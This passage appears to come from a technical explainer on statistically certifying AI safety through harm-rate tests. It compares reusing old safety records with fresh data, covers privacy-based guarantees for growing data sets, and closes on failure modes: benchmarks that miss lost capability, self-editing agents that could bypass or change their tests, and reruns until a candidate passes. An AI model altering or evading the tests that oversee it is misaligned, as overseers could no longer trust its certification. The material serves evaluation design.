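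Keeping the old records often makes only a modest difference to how much new data a test needs. At a steady 7% harm, a test on fresh data alone needs about 960 records. A test that keeps the old 1,000 needs about 790 new ones if the learner has seen one rounded score, and 1,210 if it has seen one exact score. If studying the old failures let the developer reduce harm from 7% to 6%, a fresh test with a suitable bet would need only about 520 records. The old records may therefore be more useful for training than for testing.

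Old records are also less useful when the new candidate resembles the one that failed. Suppose a candidate with a true harm rate of 7% is unlucky and causes harm on 80 of the 1,000 records. A close copy will cause harm on about the same 80, leaving a bettor who guessed 7% with a wealth of only about 5. On fresh records, the copy would be expected to cause harm on about 70, which would give the bettor a wealth of about 251.

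The tester must choose between the two tests before seeing how the candidate performs on the old records. A tester who cannot decide can run both and give each half of the attempt's share. This doubles the wealth that either test requires, which takes about 125 more records at 7% harm.

A table of limits allows the same comparison. The limits below come from the evenly spread confidence sequence at a 0.5% level and apply to a learner that sees only verdicts and stops at the first pass.

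| New safety records | Old 1,000 and new records together | New records only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 102 of 1,500 (6.8%) | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |
| 1,000 | 144 of 2,000 (7.2%) | 61 of 1,000 (6.1%) |
| 3,000 | 318 of 4,000 (8.0%) | 230 of 3,000 (7.7%) |

The old records matter most when new ones are scarce. Once the developer has collected three times as many new records as old, the old records raise the permitted harm rate by only about 0.3 points.

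### Releasing scores while the data grow

The combined test relies on a list of possible histories, so it suits verdicts and short answers. For numerical scores with added noise, *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2024) provides the first guarantees that hold while the data set is still growing. Earlier proofs required all data to be collected before the first question.

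In this setting, an analyst waits until the data set has n₀ records, then asks about averages, such as a candidate's harm rate, as it grows to n records. The tester computes each answer from the records collected so far and adds Gaussian noise. The analyst may use earlier answers to decide what to ask next and when. The timing needs no separate correction because the analyst bases it on answers that are already private.

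The proof extends the thought experiment of Jung and colleagues, in which a new data set replaces the original after the tester has reported all the scores. For growing data, the comparison uses only the records that existed when the analyst asked the question. The growth ratio n/n₀ appears in the error bound only in the terms for the small chance that the privacy protection fails. Later answers use less privacy, since each record has less influence on a larger average. With the same noise, an answer based on 2,000 records uses a quarter as much privacy as one based on 1,000, by the proof's measure.

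The main version of the guarantee requires the analyst to fix the number of questions at each stage in advance. In a more flexible version, the analyst decides the number as the data arrive, and a privacy filter stops the run before the total privacy loss exceeds a set limit.

For the running example, the guarantee is still much too weak. Suppose the developer asks ten questions at equal intervals while the safety set grows from 1,000 to 2,000 records. With the best choice of constant noise, Marchant and Rubinstein's formula gives a margin of about 37 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their formula for splitting gives about 12 points if the developer splits the 2,000 records into ten parts. Their method did better than splitting in calculations for data sets that started with 500,000 records, with a tolerance of 10 points.

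### What all the methods assume

All these guarantees assume that the safety records represent the cases a candidate will handle in service. The combined test relies on this assumption more than a fresh test does, because it keeps using old records. Suppose users' requests change, and a candidate that caused harm in 2% of the old cases causes harm in 12% of current ones. It would have about 20 harmful records among the old 1,000 and 120 among the new 1,000, for a total of 140. The limit is 144, so the candidate would pass even though it clearly fails on current cases. A tester who expects such changes can retire old records on a schedule set in advance. Marchant and Rubinstein also assume a stable population and leave changing ones to future work.

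The measure of harm must also include the harms that matter. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of accepted updates can raise an agent's measured score while lowering its true score, even if the agent does not try to deceive anyone. In the proof, a benchmark counts only tasks that the agent solves within a time limit. After an update, the agent can solve more tasks within the limit but fail at others that it used to solve more slowly, and the benchmark cannot detect the loss. More records would not help, because they all have the same time limit. The paper recommends periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. A safety test has the same weakness if it observes each case too briefly for some harms to appear.

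Finally, the candidate must not be able to bypass or change the test, which is a practical concern for agents that edit their own tools and instructions. Lonkar notes that updating an agent's prompt, information retrieval or output format can alter the evidence that later tests rely on. Wu and colleagues therefore keep everything the test relies on in a layer that candidates cannot rewrite. A developer who wants to change that layer must justify the change separately, because a certificate issued under the old rules does not cover it.

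The protected layer also has to prevent unrecorded retries, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its inputs grouped differently, the substance of 11% to 21% of its open-ended chat responses changed. A tester could therefore rerun a failed candidate on the same records until it passes, and each rerun would be another attempt. To prevent this, the tester should store the result of the first run on each record and use it in every later calculation.
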